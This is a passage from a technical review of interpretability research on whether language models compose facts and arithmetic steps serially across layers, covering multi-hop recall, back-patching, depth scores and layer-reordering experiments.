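The dials easily rule out the immediate neighbours of 95, but 85 and 105 match it perfectly on three of the four. An error of more than 18 degrees on the remaining dial would put one of them ahead. Real models have other information, including the position on the line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the dials with longer periods have larger magnitudes. The true gap is therefore probably wider, but a wrong number can still share nearly all the features of the right one.

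In other tasks, the correct answer often has a larger margin over the alternatives. No other animal fits "has fur, barks and fetches sticks" nearly as well as a dog, so the evidence for "dog" can weaken considerably before another answer scores higher.

There is some direct evidence that small losses of support for the right answer matter in arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The sample is small and the difference slight, but the result suggests that an undamaged model already gets some sums wrong by a narrow margin. Averaging the outputs of parallel layers would reduce that support further, even if every neuron still responded to its pattern.

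Writing the answer as text makes small numerical errors worse. To write the first digit of 49.50, Llama 2 has to determine whether 16.50 × 3 is more or less than 50. An estimate that is 2% too high changes the 4 to a 5, and the rest of the solution builds on the wrong digit. Lowering a word's probability does no such harm if the word is still the most likely one. The model still writes "dog" if its probability falls from 90% to 40%, and later tokens are computed from the same word.

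So arithmetic could consist mostly of accumulated lookup and still be the first ability to fail. Repeating Kim and Lim's random-vector control on a set of short sums would help to distinguish this from serial composition. If subtracting a random vector did about as much damage as subtracting the lost term, arithmetic would be sensitive to any disturbance. If subtracting the lost term did much more damage, the later layer probably needed the information in it.

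A fair comparison between arithmetic and factual questions would also match them by margin, the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one, because questions with the same accuracy can have very different margins.

The size of the mistakes would also help. Weak support should mostly produce answers that share features with the right one, such as its rough size or last digit. If one of the numbers never arrived, the answers should often be far off. The products in the clothing problem look like the first kind of mistake, and 364 for 32 × 6 looks more like the second. Shrestha and colleagues' test with one-token answers already produces wrong digits that researchers could sort this way.

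## Testing recall that takes two or more hops

Errors in multi-hop recall, where a model combines facts it has learned, are easier to diagnose than errors in arithmetic, where wrong numbers have much in common with the right one. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon, who links the two facts but isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity. If the model gets both facts right when asked for them separately but fails the combined question, it failed to combine facts it could recall. Because the answer is a short name, the error can't come from a long written solution.

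### Early layers for the first hop, later layers for the second

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families process questions like this one. They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

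The researchers used Patchscopes to find out where an entity first appears. They saved the residual stream at one token and layer, then inserted it into a second prompt that lists short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. The model then describes what the inserted vector represents. If it wrote about John Lennon, they counted the vector as encoding him. They did this at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and at the end of the whole question. They also looked for information moving between the two positions, partly by blocking attention from one to the other in seven layers at a time.

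The table gives the average layer at which each stage first appeared in Llama 2 7B.

| Stage | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity appears at the end of the description | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Information moves to the end of the question | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Final answer appears at the end of the question | 16.2 | 17.5 |

When the model answers correctly, early layers resolve the first hop, attention in the middle layers carries the result forward, and later layers resolve the second hop. This is the order expected from serial composition. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a similar pattern in its trained model. After layer 5, the relation word becomes less probable at the second position and the final answer becomes more probable.

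When Llama 2 7B fails, information seems to move on before the bridge entity appears. Some of this difference between wrong and correct answers may come from the method. For correct answers, blocking attention counted as having an effect only if it made the answer wrong, while for wrong answers any change in the text counted, which is easier to trigger. Decoding found the bridge entity in only 56% of the correct cases and 41% of the wrong ones, so the averages leave out many questions.

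A model can store both facts needed for a two-hop question and still run out of layers to combine them. Suppose it stores "Lennon's wife was Ono" only in layer 7 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 9. Layer 7 has already run, so the model can't use it to look up his wife. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) argues that transformers may therefore have to store the same facts twice, once in early layers and once in later ones.

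### Feeding a later state into an earlier layer

If the model fails because its computation has already passed the layers with the right knowledge, sending the later result back through those layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They saved the residual stream at one token in a later layer, ran the question again, and inserted the saved vector at the same token in an earlier layer. The remaining layers then ran as usual. Back-patching is roughly the opposite of running layers in parallel, because it adds sequential steps instead of removing them.

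Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. In Llama 2 7B it repaired 41% at the end of the description and 42% at the end of the question.

Luck could account for some of these repairs, because a failure counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the answer, 39% of failures would be repaired by luck. Real attempts are not independent, and the successful ones in Llama 2 13B clustered in particular layers, which luck wouldn't explain. I expect that testing back-patching on single facts the model gets wrong would settle much of this. If it repaired those equally often, it would have little to do with combining facts.

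### Answers that come before the bridge

A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question without using the bridge entity. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear in the same texts, so a model could link them directly. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such shortcuts by testing each model on two incomplete versions of each question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", these were "The spouse of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer is". If the model answered either version correctly, they dropped the full question. This removed about 14% of the questions for Llama 2 7B.

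A model can't memorise a shortcut for every two-hop question, because there are too many combinations. With 1,000 people and 10 relations, there are 10,000 single facts but 100,000 two-hop questions. The model is more likely to have memorised the famous combinations. A shortcut is a single lookup, so the model could still answer those questions correctly when its layers run in parallel, even if real two-hop recall failed.

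*Layer-Order Inversion* challenges the sequential account more directly. It applies Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, which has questions with two to four hops. The main analysis covers questions where the model got the full answer and each individual fact right. For each question, it compares the layer where the first bridge entity appears, at the last token of the subject, with the layer where the final answer appears, at the last token of the question. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on questions where both the bridge entity and the answer could be decoded.

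| Hops | Questions | Answer appears first | Answer appears first or in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

At two hops, the bridge entity appears at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, but the order is reversed in more than a third of the individual questions. The main text's report of no inversion at two hops is therefore true only of the averages. At four hops, the averages reverse too, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at 5.6. They become nearly equal, at 5.8 and 5.9, when the researchers discard the 90% of decoded texts that least resemble the question. GPT-J's four-hop averages keep the expected order, with the first bridge entity at 5.4 and the answer at 9.5.

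The researchers propose that early MLPs recall many related facts at once, including facts several hops ahead, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the answer. Each token can draw on the words before it, so by the end of the question the model may have enough context to recall the answer without first identifying every bridge entity. In the Lennon example, "spouse" and "Imagine" together might lead the model to recall Ono as early as it recalls Lennon. Recalling the facts step by step would then be the most common route to the answer, but not the only one.

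To check whether the early recall affects the answer, the researchers patched in activations from a run with a corrupted subject, one position and layer at a time. In GPT-J, patching early layers at the last few tokens lowered the correct answer's probability more than patching them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. Llama 3 8B has the clearest inversion, but the evidence that it relies on that inversion is weaker than for GPT-J.

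### Whether later layers use what decoding finds

Patchscopes shows that a model can get an entity out of a vector, but the original run may not have done so. The decoding run has its own layers, which might work out Lennon from a vector that contains only "performer" and "Imagine". He would then seem to appear at an earlier layer than he really did. Biran and colleagues also tried every target layer and sampled three texts each time, which gives about 96 texts per source layer in a 32-layer model. Common names can turn up by accident in that many texts. Decoding vectors from unrelated questions would show how often this happens.

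Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested separately whether Llama 2 recalls the bridge entity, which links the two hops, and whether it then uses it. To measure recall, they treated the vector at the end of the description as if it had come from the last layer, and read off the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. In the 7B model, swaps such as changing "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" raised the right entity's score up to 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. That peak is in the last layer, so no later layer can use what appears there.

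For the second hop, they changed the vector x slightly in the direction that most increases recall,

x + α∇recall(x),

and checked whether the model's predictions became more like its predictions for the equivalent single-fact question, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity as

−½[H(p₁, p₂) + H(p₂, p₁)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sets of next-token probabilities and H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when they disagree. Similarity rose in at most 64% of cases in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model. Both hops worked together in up to 46% of cases in the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance. Some types of question did far better. For the founder of a person's university, the second-hop figure exceeded 80% in all three model sizes. These percentages count only the direction of the change, so they don't tell us how much the bridge entity matters to the answer.

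Editing a fact at a chosen layer tests order more directly. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of one MLP in GPT-J to store a new fact, such as that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower. They then asked the model about the fact alone, in different words, and as part of a two-hop question.

| Edited layer | First fact, alone | First fact, in two hops | Second fact, alone | Second fact, in two hops |
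|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

A new first fact works best when it is edited into an early layer. However, late edits also work badly when the model needs only that one fact, which could explain much of the decline in later layers. The results for second facts are more convincing. Editing a later layer makes the second fact harder to recall alone but more useful in a two-hop question, which is what we would expect if the second lookup happens late. Still, the best single-layer edit succeeded only a tenth of the time. Storing the second fact in six layers at once raised that to 39.8% but made the model's text much less fluent.

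Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, changed the bridge entity itself. Shi first fine-tuned models on new facts, such as a person's new country. The models could state the new country but correctly answered only about 30% of two-hop questions that depended on it. Replacing the vector at the description of the country with the one the model has when it reads the new country's name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% on fill-in-the-blank questions. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The later layers therefore use the identity of the bridge entity, at least on these questions.

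In the original Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the bridge entity helped in layers 2 to 10 but not in late layers. Yet the model kept using that position until about layer 24 of 28. A long stretch of layers may therefore use the bridge entity, which would allow some redundancy when layers run in parallel.

But putting facts in the right order isn't enough. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained first-hop facts into layers 0 to 12 and second-hop facts into layers 12 to 24, and the model still failed to combine them. Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to output a new fact without giving the bridge entity the form that later layers read.

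Together, the editing and replacement experiments support the view that some answers depend on a serial route, but the decoding results give good reason to doubt that every answer takes it.

### A matched test

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares matched one-hop and multi-hop questions when layers are shuffled or run in parallel. The claim that running layers in parallel damages multi-hop recall in particular is therefore inferred from results on mathematics and ARC and from studies of circuits. This evidence is indirect because mathematical performance is also fragile for other reasons, ARC mixes different kinds of questions, and the circuit studies describe models whose layers run in their normal order.

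The test itself would be fairly simple. For each two-hop question, the model would get four prompts.

| Prompt | Right answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The performer of Imagine is | John Lennon | The first fact |
| The spouse of John Lennon is | Yoko Ono | The second fact |
| The spouse of John Lennon, the performer of Imagine, is | Yoko Ono | The second fact in a longer question |
| The spouse of the performer of Imagine is | Yoko Ono | Both facts combined |

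The researchers would keep only questions for which the unmodified model gets all four prompts right, and drop those it can answer by shortcut. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) similarly selects questions that the original model can answer both freely and from a list of options, and finds that pruning often breaks free answers before multiple-choice ones. Scoring the first token of a free answer is therefore a more sensitive test than offering options. The researchers would also have to drop questions where the bridge entity and the answer start with the same token, because a model that stopped at the bridge entity would be scored as correct.

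Next, the same layers would run in parallel for all four prompts, with updates added at full size. The prompts are selected so that accuracy starts at 100%, and chance is close to zero, so retention is the accuracy that remains. Matching the prompts by margin would prevent the combined questions from failing only because they were harder to begin with.

Lower retention on two-hop questions would not by itself show that the model composes facts serially. If a parallel run preserved each single fact 90% of the time, independently, we would expect only 81% of two-hop questions to survive. A more useful measure is how many two-hop questions fail even though both of their single facts survive. If many do, the model has kept the facts but lost the ability to combine them.

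The position of the parallel layers should also matter. In Llama 2 7B, the bridge entity appears at layer 9 on average and the final answer at layer 16. Running layers 6 to 17 in parallel would cover both stages, while running layers 18 to 29 would usually cover neither. If the sequential account is right, the gap between one-hop and two-hop questions should be much larger when layers 6 to 17 are parallel. If the gap were the same in both cases, the bridge entity would be a poor explanation for it. Running layers 6 to 17 in pairs, or looping them as Sun and colleagues did, would show whether restoring some of the order closes the gap.

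Questions with three and four hops would help distinguish the sequential account from the one in *Layer-Order Inversion*. Retention should fall with every added hop if the model has to find each bridge entity in turn, but more slowly if early layers often recall the final answer directly. The number of hops need not equal the number of sequential layers, though. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) shows that when all the facts are in the prompt, one layer can join several pairs of them at once, so three layers can cover at least four steps. A model recalling facts from its weights can't join them this way until it has retrieved them, so the test should leave the facts out of the prompt.

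## Checking whether harder problems use more layers

If the serial account is right, problems with more steps should use more layers, and their later steps should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for both patterns in models whose layers ran in their normal order. They mostly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from 2024, and focused on mathematics because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to rearranged layers. They found neither, which is a serious problem for the serial account unless their measurements could have missed the dependent steps.

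### Skipping one layer at a time

The researchers ran ten random GSM8K problems through the model, skipped one layer, and measured how much the update of every later layer changed. If h(l) is the stream that normally enters layer l, and h̄(l) is the stream that enters it after the skip, the relative change is

‖f_l(h(l)) − f_l(h̄(l))‖ / ‖f_l(h(l))‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. They took the largest value over all tokens and problems, because a layer might matter only at the rare tokens that need deep computation.

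When layer 40 is skipped, layer 41 receives exactly the input that layer 40 would have received, just as it would if the two layers ran in parallel. The numerator is therefore the term that is lost when they run in parallel. So for neighbouring layers, the experiment also indicates how much running the pair in parallel would disturb the later layer.

On mathematical problems, skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates made by later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's predictions about as much. So the layers in the second half seem to make contributions that the model needs but that depend little on one another, which is consistent with accumulated lookup.

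In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few near the top. Later tokens therefore mainly use what the first half of the layers computed for earlier tokens.

Several other measurements change at about the same depth. In much of the first half of the model, updates tend to point against the residual stream, which the researchers interpret as erasing information. From the middle onwards, updates are smaller relative to the stream and tend to point along it, strengthening what is already there. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions also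 begin to approach the final one around the middle.

If the second half works this way, running its layers in pairs should do little harm. Llama 2 7B Chat fits this prediction, since it kept nearly all of its GSM8K accuracy with six pairs in the upper half of the stack. The Qwen3 models fit less well, since they lost a quarter or more of their scores with five late pairs. Csordás and colleagues found that Qwen3 models use more of their layers than Llama models do, and that the two halves differ less in Qwen3 models, which may partly explain their larger losses.

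In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the lower layers seem to gather information without building on one another's results from earlier tokens. A single layer, around layer 40 of 64, then combines most of that information. Pairing that layer with a neighbour should therefore do more harm than pairing two layers well below it.

### How long the model uses each token

Csordás and colleagues used a method they call residual erasure to find out when the model stops using a token. They replaced the residual stream at one token, after one layer, with an average vector that carries no information about the problem. If the answer's probabilities changed, some higher layer was still using that token.

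Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a short arithmetic question depended on every token until about the middle layer, and not much on any of them after that. If the model had worked through the question one step at a time, the numbers for the later steps should have stayed important for longer. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again had little effect. Integrated gradients, which uses slopes to estimate how much each token and layer contributed to the answer, led to the same conclusion.

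Erasure shows only when the rest of the model stops reading a number from its original position. In the arithmetic circuits that Stolfo and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues traced, attention copies the numbers to the last position, and MLPs there do the calculation. A model could copy all the numbers at about the same depth and then combine them in several dependent steps, and erasing the original positions would give the same result as if it had combined them all at once. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the model fetching the numbers one step at a time, but only weak evidence against it calculating in steps once they have arrived.

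### The depth score

Individual examples can mislead, so the researchers also defined a depth score that summarises which layers matter most. If e_l is the importance of layer l and the model has L layers, the score is

d = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + … + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L).

The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. If a model's four layers have importance 4, 3, 2 and 1, in order from first to last, the score is 2. If the order is reversed, the score is 3. Csordás and colleagues measured a layer's importance by how much skipping it affects later layers, or the model's predictions, at later tokens.

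They calculated the score for MATH, a set of mathematics problems with graded difficulty, and for the multi-hop questions in MQuAKE, using 20 random examples at each difficulty level or number of hops. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops in Llama 3.1 70B, the smaller Llama, or the three Qwen 3 models they tested.

Twenty examples are enough to reveal a large shift towards later layers, but a shift of a layer or two could easily go unnoticed. The score also divides by total importance, so it measures only how importance is distributed across the layers. If a harder problem made every layer twice as important, the score would stay the same.

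A more specific limitation is that the score counts only effects on later tokens. Suppose a late layer completes a calculation at the token just before the answer, and the model writes out the result. Later tokens benefit from having the result in the text. But the researchers kept the text fixed when they skipped layers, so the score excludes this benefit and gives little weight to the layer that finished the calculation, which means it could miss the last step of a short chain.

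MATH difficulty is also a loose measure of serial work. A harder problem may need a longer written solution without needing a longer calculation at any single token.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the residual streams in Qwen2.5 14B from those in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one, so the larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers. This would explain why the four models that Calvo González and colleagues compared began to fail when a similar share of their layers ran in pairs. However, Csordás and colleagues tested only one pair of models.

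### Models trained on arithmetic from the start

The lack of deeper computation could come from the transformer design or from how people train language models. To separate these causes, Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million weights on arithmetic alone. Some were standard transformers, and others used MoEUT, which reuses the same layers at different depths so that a skill learned for an early step is also available for a later one.

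In the erasure tests, all of these models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. A standard transformer can therefore learn to carry out dependent steps in successive layers. The pattern was stronger in MoEUT, especially when it was trained to predict only the answer, not the question.

Training on answers alone also improved accuracy on calculations longer than any in the training data. On one test of long multiplications and divisions, MoEUT's accuracy rose from 36% to 63%, and the standard transformer's from 41% to 48%. The researchers based the depth result on erasure plots for four problems, which they inspected by eye.

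Fine-tuning an existing language model had much less effect. After 10,000 steps of arithmetic training, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to use later layers more, but in individual problems the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. The model still stopped using the numbers at about the same depth. General training on text seems to establish a pattern of layer use that modest further training doesn't easily change.

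### From everyday scenes to contest mathematics

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of problems from a mathematics contest for high-school students. They defined "effective depth" in three ways:

- the layer at which updates begin to point along the stream instead of against it
- the layer at which the divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum
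- the layer at which more than 30% of the five most likely tokens match those in the final prediction

Another experiment tested whether models trained to write long chains of thought use more of their layers for each token. The table compares Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, with a version trained on reasoning text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
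| Qwen2.5-14B | Update direction | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Matching tokens | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Long-reasoning version | Update direction | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Long-reasoning version | Divergence | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| Long-reasoning version | Matching tokens | 44 | 44 | 44 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the depth a model uses depends on neither difficulty nor long-reasoning training, and they attribute the better performance of long-reasoning models to the longer text those models produce. In the 14B model, however, the first measure rises by three or four layers between HellaSwag and GSM8K, though the other two hardly rise. In the 32B base model, the first measure rises from 43 to 46 while the second falls from 60 to 57.

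The measures can also be erratic. For the smallest long-reasoning model, the divergence measure gives a depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability. Their results are stronger evidence against a large difference between the tasks than against a small one.

GSM8K and HellaSwag have nearly the same effective depth, but running layers in parallel hurts performance on GSM8K far more. Measures of effective depth are therefore a poor guide to whether a task needs its layers run in order. They show how far up the stack the answer forms, which could be the same whether thirty layers each add independent evidence or each depend on the one before.

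### Composing family relations

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more carefully in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* by generating short family stories. In one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model should complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories contain no irrelevant facts and chain two to ten relations, with 100 test stories for each length. Every answer is a single token, so the model can't work out intermediate relations in writing.

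The researchers first applied the logit lens to the last token of each story, in models ranging from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task.

A difference of a few layers is about as much as we should expect. All the relations are in the prompt, so a model could combine neighbouring ones in parallel, reducing ten relations to five, then three, two and one. Ten relations would take four rounds, compared with one round for two relations.

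The logit-lens result could also occur if the model doesn't work in rounds. Short stories may provide stronger evidence for the right answer. In that case, even if each layer added some evidence independently of the others, the right answer would overtake the wrong ones at an earlier layer in a short story.

Curth and colleagues used activation patching to follow the relations more directly. They changed one word in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. Then they ran the changed story and, at one token and layer, inserted the vector from the original story. If D is the gap between the model's scores for its original answer and its new one, the recovery is

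(D after patching − D in the changed story) / (D in the original story − D in the changed story),

with negative values counted as zero. High recovery from patching the changed word means that later tokens have not yet used it, or that the last token reads it from there directly. High recovery from patching the last token means that the information has already arrived. When both are low, the information is on its way through other tokens.

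In pretrained models, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer. It also reached the last token earlier on average in stories about siblings, but not in stories with more varied relations. The researchers interpret the results as limited evidence that models use more layers to combine longer chains. The extra layers mostly come from starting earlier, so the depth score of Csordás and colleagues, which looks for a shift towards later layers, could easily miss this change.

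Training on the task produced clearer results. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA to make a limited adjustment to the attention weights.

| After training | All weights | Attention only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on longer stories rises at later layers | Yes | No |
| Longer stories use more layers to combine information | Yes | Yes |
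| Works on stories longer than any in training | Poorly | Yes |
| Still models ordinary text | No | Mostly |

The fully trained models could compose relations across layers, but they lost their general ability with language. This suggests that ordinary language models adapt their depth so little because they need their early layers for jobs such as assembling words from tokens, which leaves fewer layers free for extra steps. The fully trained models may also have done badly on longer stories because they already used all their layers on the training stories.

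### What averaging can hide

Curth and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over all the tokens in an answer. If the model needs five extra layers for ten tokens in a 100-token solution, the average depth rises by only half a layer.

Independent evidence suggests that some tokens need more layers than others. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) studied four models, including Llama 2 7B, with a trained version of the logit lens. Punctuation and words such as "the" became the model's top prediction at earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. When the answer to a factual question took several tokens, the first needed more layers than the rest. For example, after "New York", the model needs little further computation to predict "City". A written solution to a mathematics problem contains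 many such easy tokens.

The objection applies well to Hu and colleagues, but less directly to Csordás and colleagues, who describe their depth score as taking the largest effect at any later token before averaging over layers. Using a maximum has a different weakness. A single difficult token can determine it, so an easy problem with one hard calculation could get the same score as a difficult problem with ten.

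The measures are also part of the difficulty. When Curth and colleagues applied the older measures of update size and direction to the family stories, the results for pretrained models were mixed, even when they looked only at the final token. In models they had trained on the task, updates pointed less along the residual stream in longer stories, which they interpret as more new computation. The older measures can therefore detect adaptive depth when it is strong, so if ordinary language models adapt at all, the effect is probably small.

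### Designs that make layer order matter more

How much the order of the layers matters also depends on how a model connects them. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs, each with about 400 million parameters, on the same data. Their baseline is the standard pre-norm design, in which each layer reads a normalised copy of one residual stream and adds its update to that stream. In one alternative, full attention residuals, each layer reads a mix of all earlier layers' outputs, weighted according to the input. In another, hyper-connections, the model keeps several residual streams and learns how to mix them.

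The researchers swapped pairs of layers and calculated a permutation score,

P = |loss before − loss after| / loss before,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. For their 32-layer baseline, a score of 0.15 means that the swap raises perplexity by about half. They also calculated a causal score with the same formula that Csordás and colleagues used for skipped layers. Both scores follow *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, but Wang and colleagues left out the first quarter of the layers, which matter in almost every design.

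| Design, 32 layers | Permutation scores above 0.15 | Causal scores above 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 8% | 1% |
| Hyper-connections | 35% | 7% |
| Full attention residuals | 46% | 16% |

The last three quarters of a 32-layer model contain 276 pairs of layers. Swapping the two layers does this much damage in about 22 of those pairs in the standard design and about 127 with full attention residuals. The exact counts depend on the researchers' thresholds, but the gap is large. The tolerance for reordering that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 2 therefore comes partly from the standard design, and other transformers need not share it.

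The two designs that were more sensitive to layer order also benefited more from depth. Wang and colleagues made the models deeper and narrower without adding weights. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the standard model's loss from 2.759 to 2.782, but lowered the loss of the model with full attention residuals from 2.751 to 2.718. Deeper versions of both order-sensitive designs also generally predicted the text of mathematical solutions better.

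The permutation scores don't measure whether mathematics needed the layer order more than other tasks did, because they use loss on general text. Swapping layers also differs from running them in parallel, as Garcia's interchange test showed. The causal score is closer to a parallel run, and it ranks the three designs in the same order. Large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 already use related designs, so results from Llama 2 may not carry over to them. However, a modified version of each design gained less consistently from depth in the same tests.

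Changing how a model is trained can have a similar effect without changing its design. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of the middle layers during training. The resulting 24-layer models had higher depth scores than an ordinary model, most clearly in mathematics. The model grown with the better of their methods scored 18.6% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model. The gap was smaller on factual questions answered from memory, at 19.1% compared with 18.6%.

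We would expect this if mathematics benefits from dependent steps and factual recall mostly doesn't. But the depth score isn't a reliable guide to how well a model reasons. A model with a different normalisation method had a lower depth score than the ordinary model but scored higher on simple synthetic reasoning tasks, 44.4% against 34.8%.

In a rare comparison of tasks under reordering, Kapl and colleagues also swapped neighbouring blocks of one, two, four or eight layers and tested the models on LAMBADA and on a synthetic task about the values of variables. Swapping single layers did little harm outside the first layers. Larger swaps generally hurt the variable task more than LAMBADA, and swapping blocks of eight reduced the ordinary model to chance accuracy. Reversing four late layers did that model relatively little harm, which agrees with the weak dependence that Csordás and colleagues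 found in the second half of Llama.

### A fixed sequence of steps

These findings are consistent with a version of the serial account in which the chain of dependent steps has a fixed length. Suppose a model needs three stages to write the result of any calculation, one each at layers 10, 16 and 22. It would go through these stages twice for a word problem with two calculations and eight times for one with eight. The harder problem would need more tokens but no more layers. Running layers 10 to 22 in parallel would still break every calculation in both problems.

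Csordás and colleagues describe their models as using a fixed circuit, and note that chain of thought moves composition out of the residual stream and into the text. They take this as evidence that the models do not break problems into parts within a single pass. Their experiments support that conclusion for long chains that grow with the problem, but don't rule out a short chain in the first half of the model, where the researchers found that layers depend on one another.

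Several other results are consistent with models using a fixed sequence of steps for easy and hard problems. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* found largely the same critical layers at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. The long-reasoning models that Hu and colleagues tested write much more text without using more depth per token. Gupta and colleagues found that models answering multiple-choice questions first bring the valid options to the top of their predictions, then choose between them in later layers. This order applies to both easy and hard questions.

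But accumulated lookup also predicts a constant depth, because every layer would add its evidence however hard the problem was. The fixed-sequence explanation removes an objection to the serial account but provides no evidence for it. It is also incomplete if the small differences in the family stories are real. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), which studied choosing layers separately for each input, also found that harder tasks spread computation more evenly over the layers.

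Running layers in parallel could test whether harder problems use more layers, but the overall score on GSM8K would be misleading. Suppose running layers in parallel lowers the success rate for each calculation from 99% to 90%, and one wrong result spoils the answer. The model would keep 83% of its accuracy on problems with two calculations but only 47% on problems with eight, even though the damage to each calculation was the same. Researchers would need to score each written calculation separately, giving the model the correct solution up to that point. If the model uses the same sequence of layers for every problem, calculations of similar size should fail equally often in short and long problems.

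The family stories would be a good test of adaptive depth because the model can't write out the extra steps as text. If the model uses the same sequence of layers for every story, running layers in parallel should hurt performance on short and long stories about equally when their margins are equal. If longer stories need more dependent layers, performance on them should fall more. In that case, the patching results suggest that the gap should be widest when the parallel block covers the earlier layers where the model begins to combine the relations in longer stories.

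Neither test would distinguish a fixed chain from accumulated lookup, but measuring the lost term at each token of a GSM8K solution could. If writing a result depends on a chain of layers and writing the surrounding words doesn't, the lost term should be larger relative to the later layer's update just before the digits of a result than before words such as "so" and "the". Digits might produce a larger lost term for other reasons, so equally predictable words and numbers from text without calculations would serve as a control.

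## Telling missing depth from unfamiliar inputs

When layers run in parallel, all but the first read a residual stream unlike any they received in training. A model could therefore fail at arithmetic because its layers respond badly to unfamiliar inputs, even if arithmetic needs very few sequential steps. Retraining helps distinguish this problem from missing depth. If a model relearns a task while its layers still run in parallel, the task doesn't need the depth that running them in parallel removed.

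### How a layer can make up for the lost term

In the earlier example with a single number, the first layer added h/3, the second added h²/10, and running them in parallel from h = 3 lost 0.7. Training could repair this by changing the second layer so that it adds 8h²/45 instead. It would then add 1.6 when it reads 3, which is what it used to add when it read 4. More generally, if the later layer learns

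g(h) = f_2(h + f_1(h)),

the parallel pair gives exactly the same output as the original sequence, for every input.

Whether a layer can learn g depends on how much one layer can compute, because g combines the work of two layers. Correcting for a slightly shifted input is easy, but a lookup that depends on the result of another lookup is much harder, and a single layer may be unable to do it with any weights. Other layers could still take over the second lookup if training can change them too.

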